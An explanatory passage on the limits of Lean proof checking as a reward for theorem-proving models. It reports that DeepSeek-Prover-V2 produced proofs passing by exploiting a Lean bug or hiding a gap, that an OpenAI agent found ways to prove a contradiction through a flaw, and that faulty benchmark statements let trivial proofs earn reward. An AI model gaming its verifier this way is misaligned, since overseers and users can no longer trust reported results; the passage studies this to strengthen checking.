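Proof checkers such as Lean, which Kim and Yun used to reward individual proof steps, are much stricter, but Lean can still have bugs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug that let a command report success without a complete proof. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another of the model's attempts, which passed both Lean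 and a scan for Lean's placeholder for missing proofs. Listing the proof's assumptions exposed the gap.

Lean's developers have fixed that bug, and AI systems now help them find others. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), one recent version of Lean fixed a flaw found with the help of an OpenAI model, and a later version fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of those three to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A second, independent checker offers some protection against such flaws.

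No checker can verify that the formal statement means what its writer intended. In Lean's whole numbers from zero upwards, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, many of which may be duplicates or false alarms, but Lean could confirm the fault in 398 cases. Some of the statements were false, so no valid proof could earn the reward. Others had contradictory assumptions, so a trivial proof was enough.
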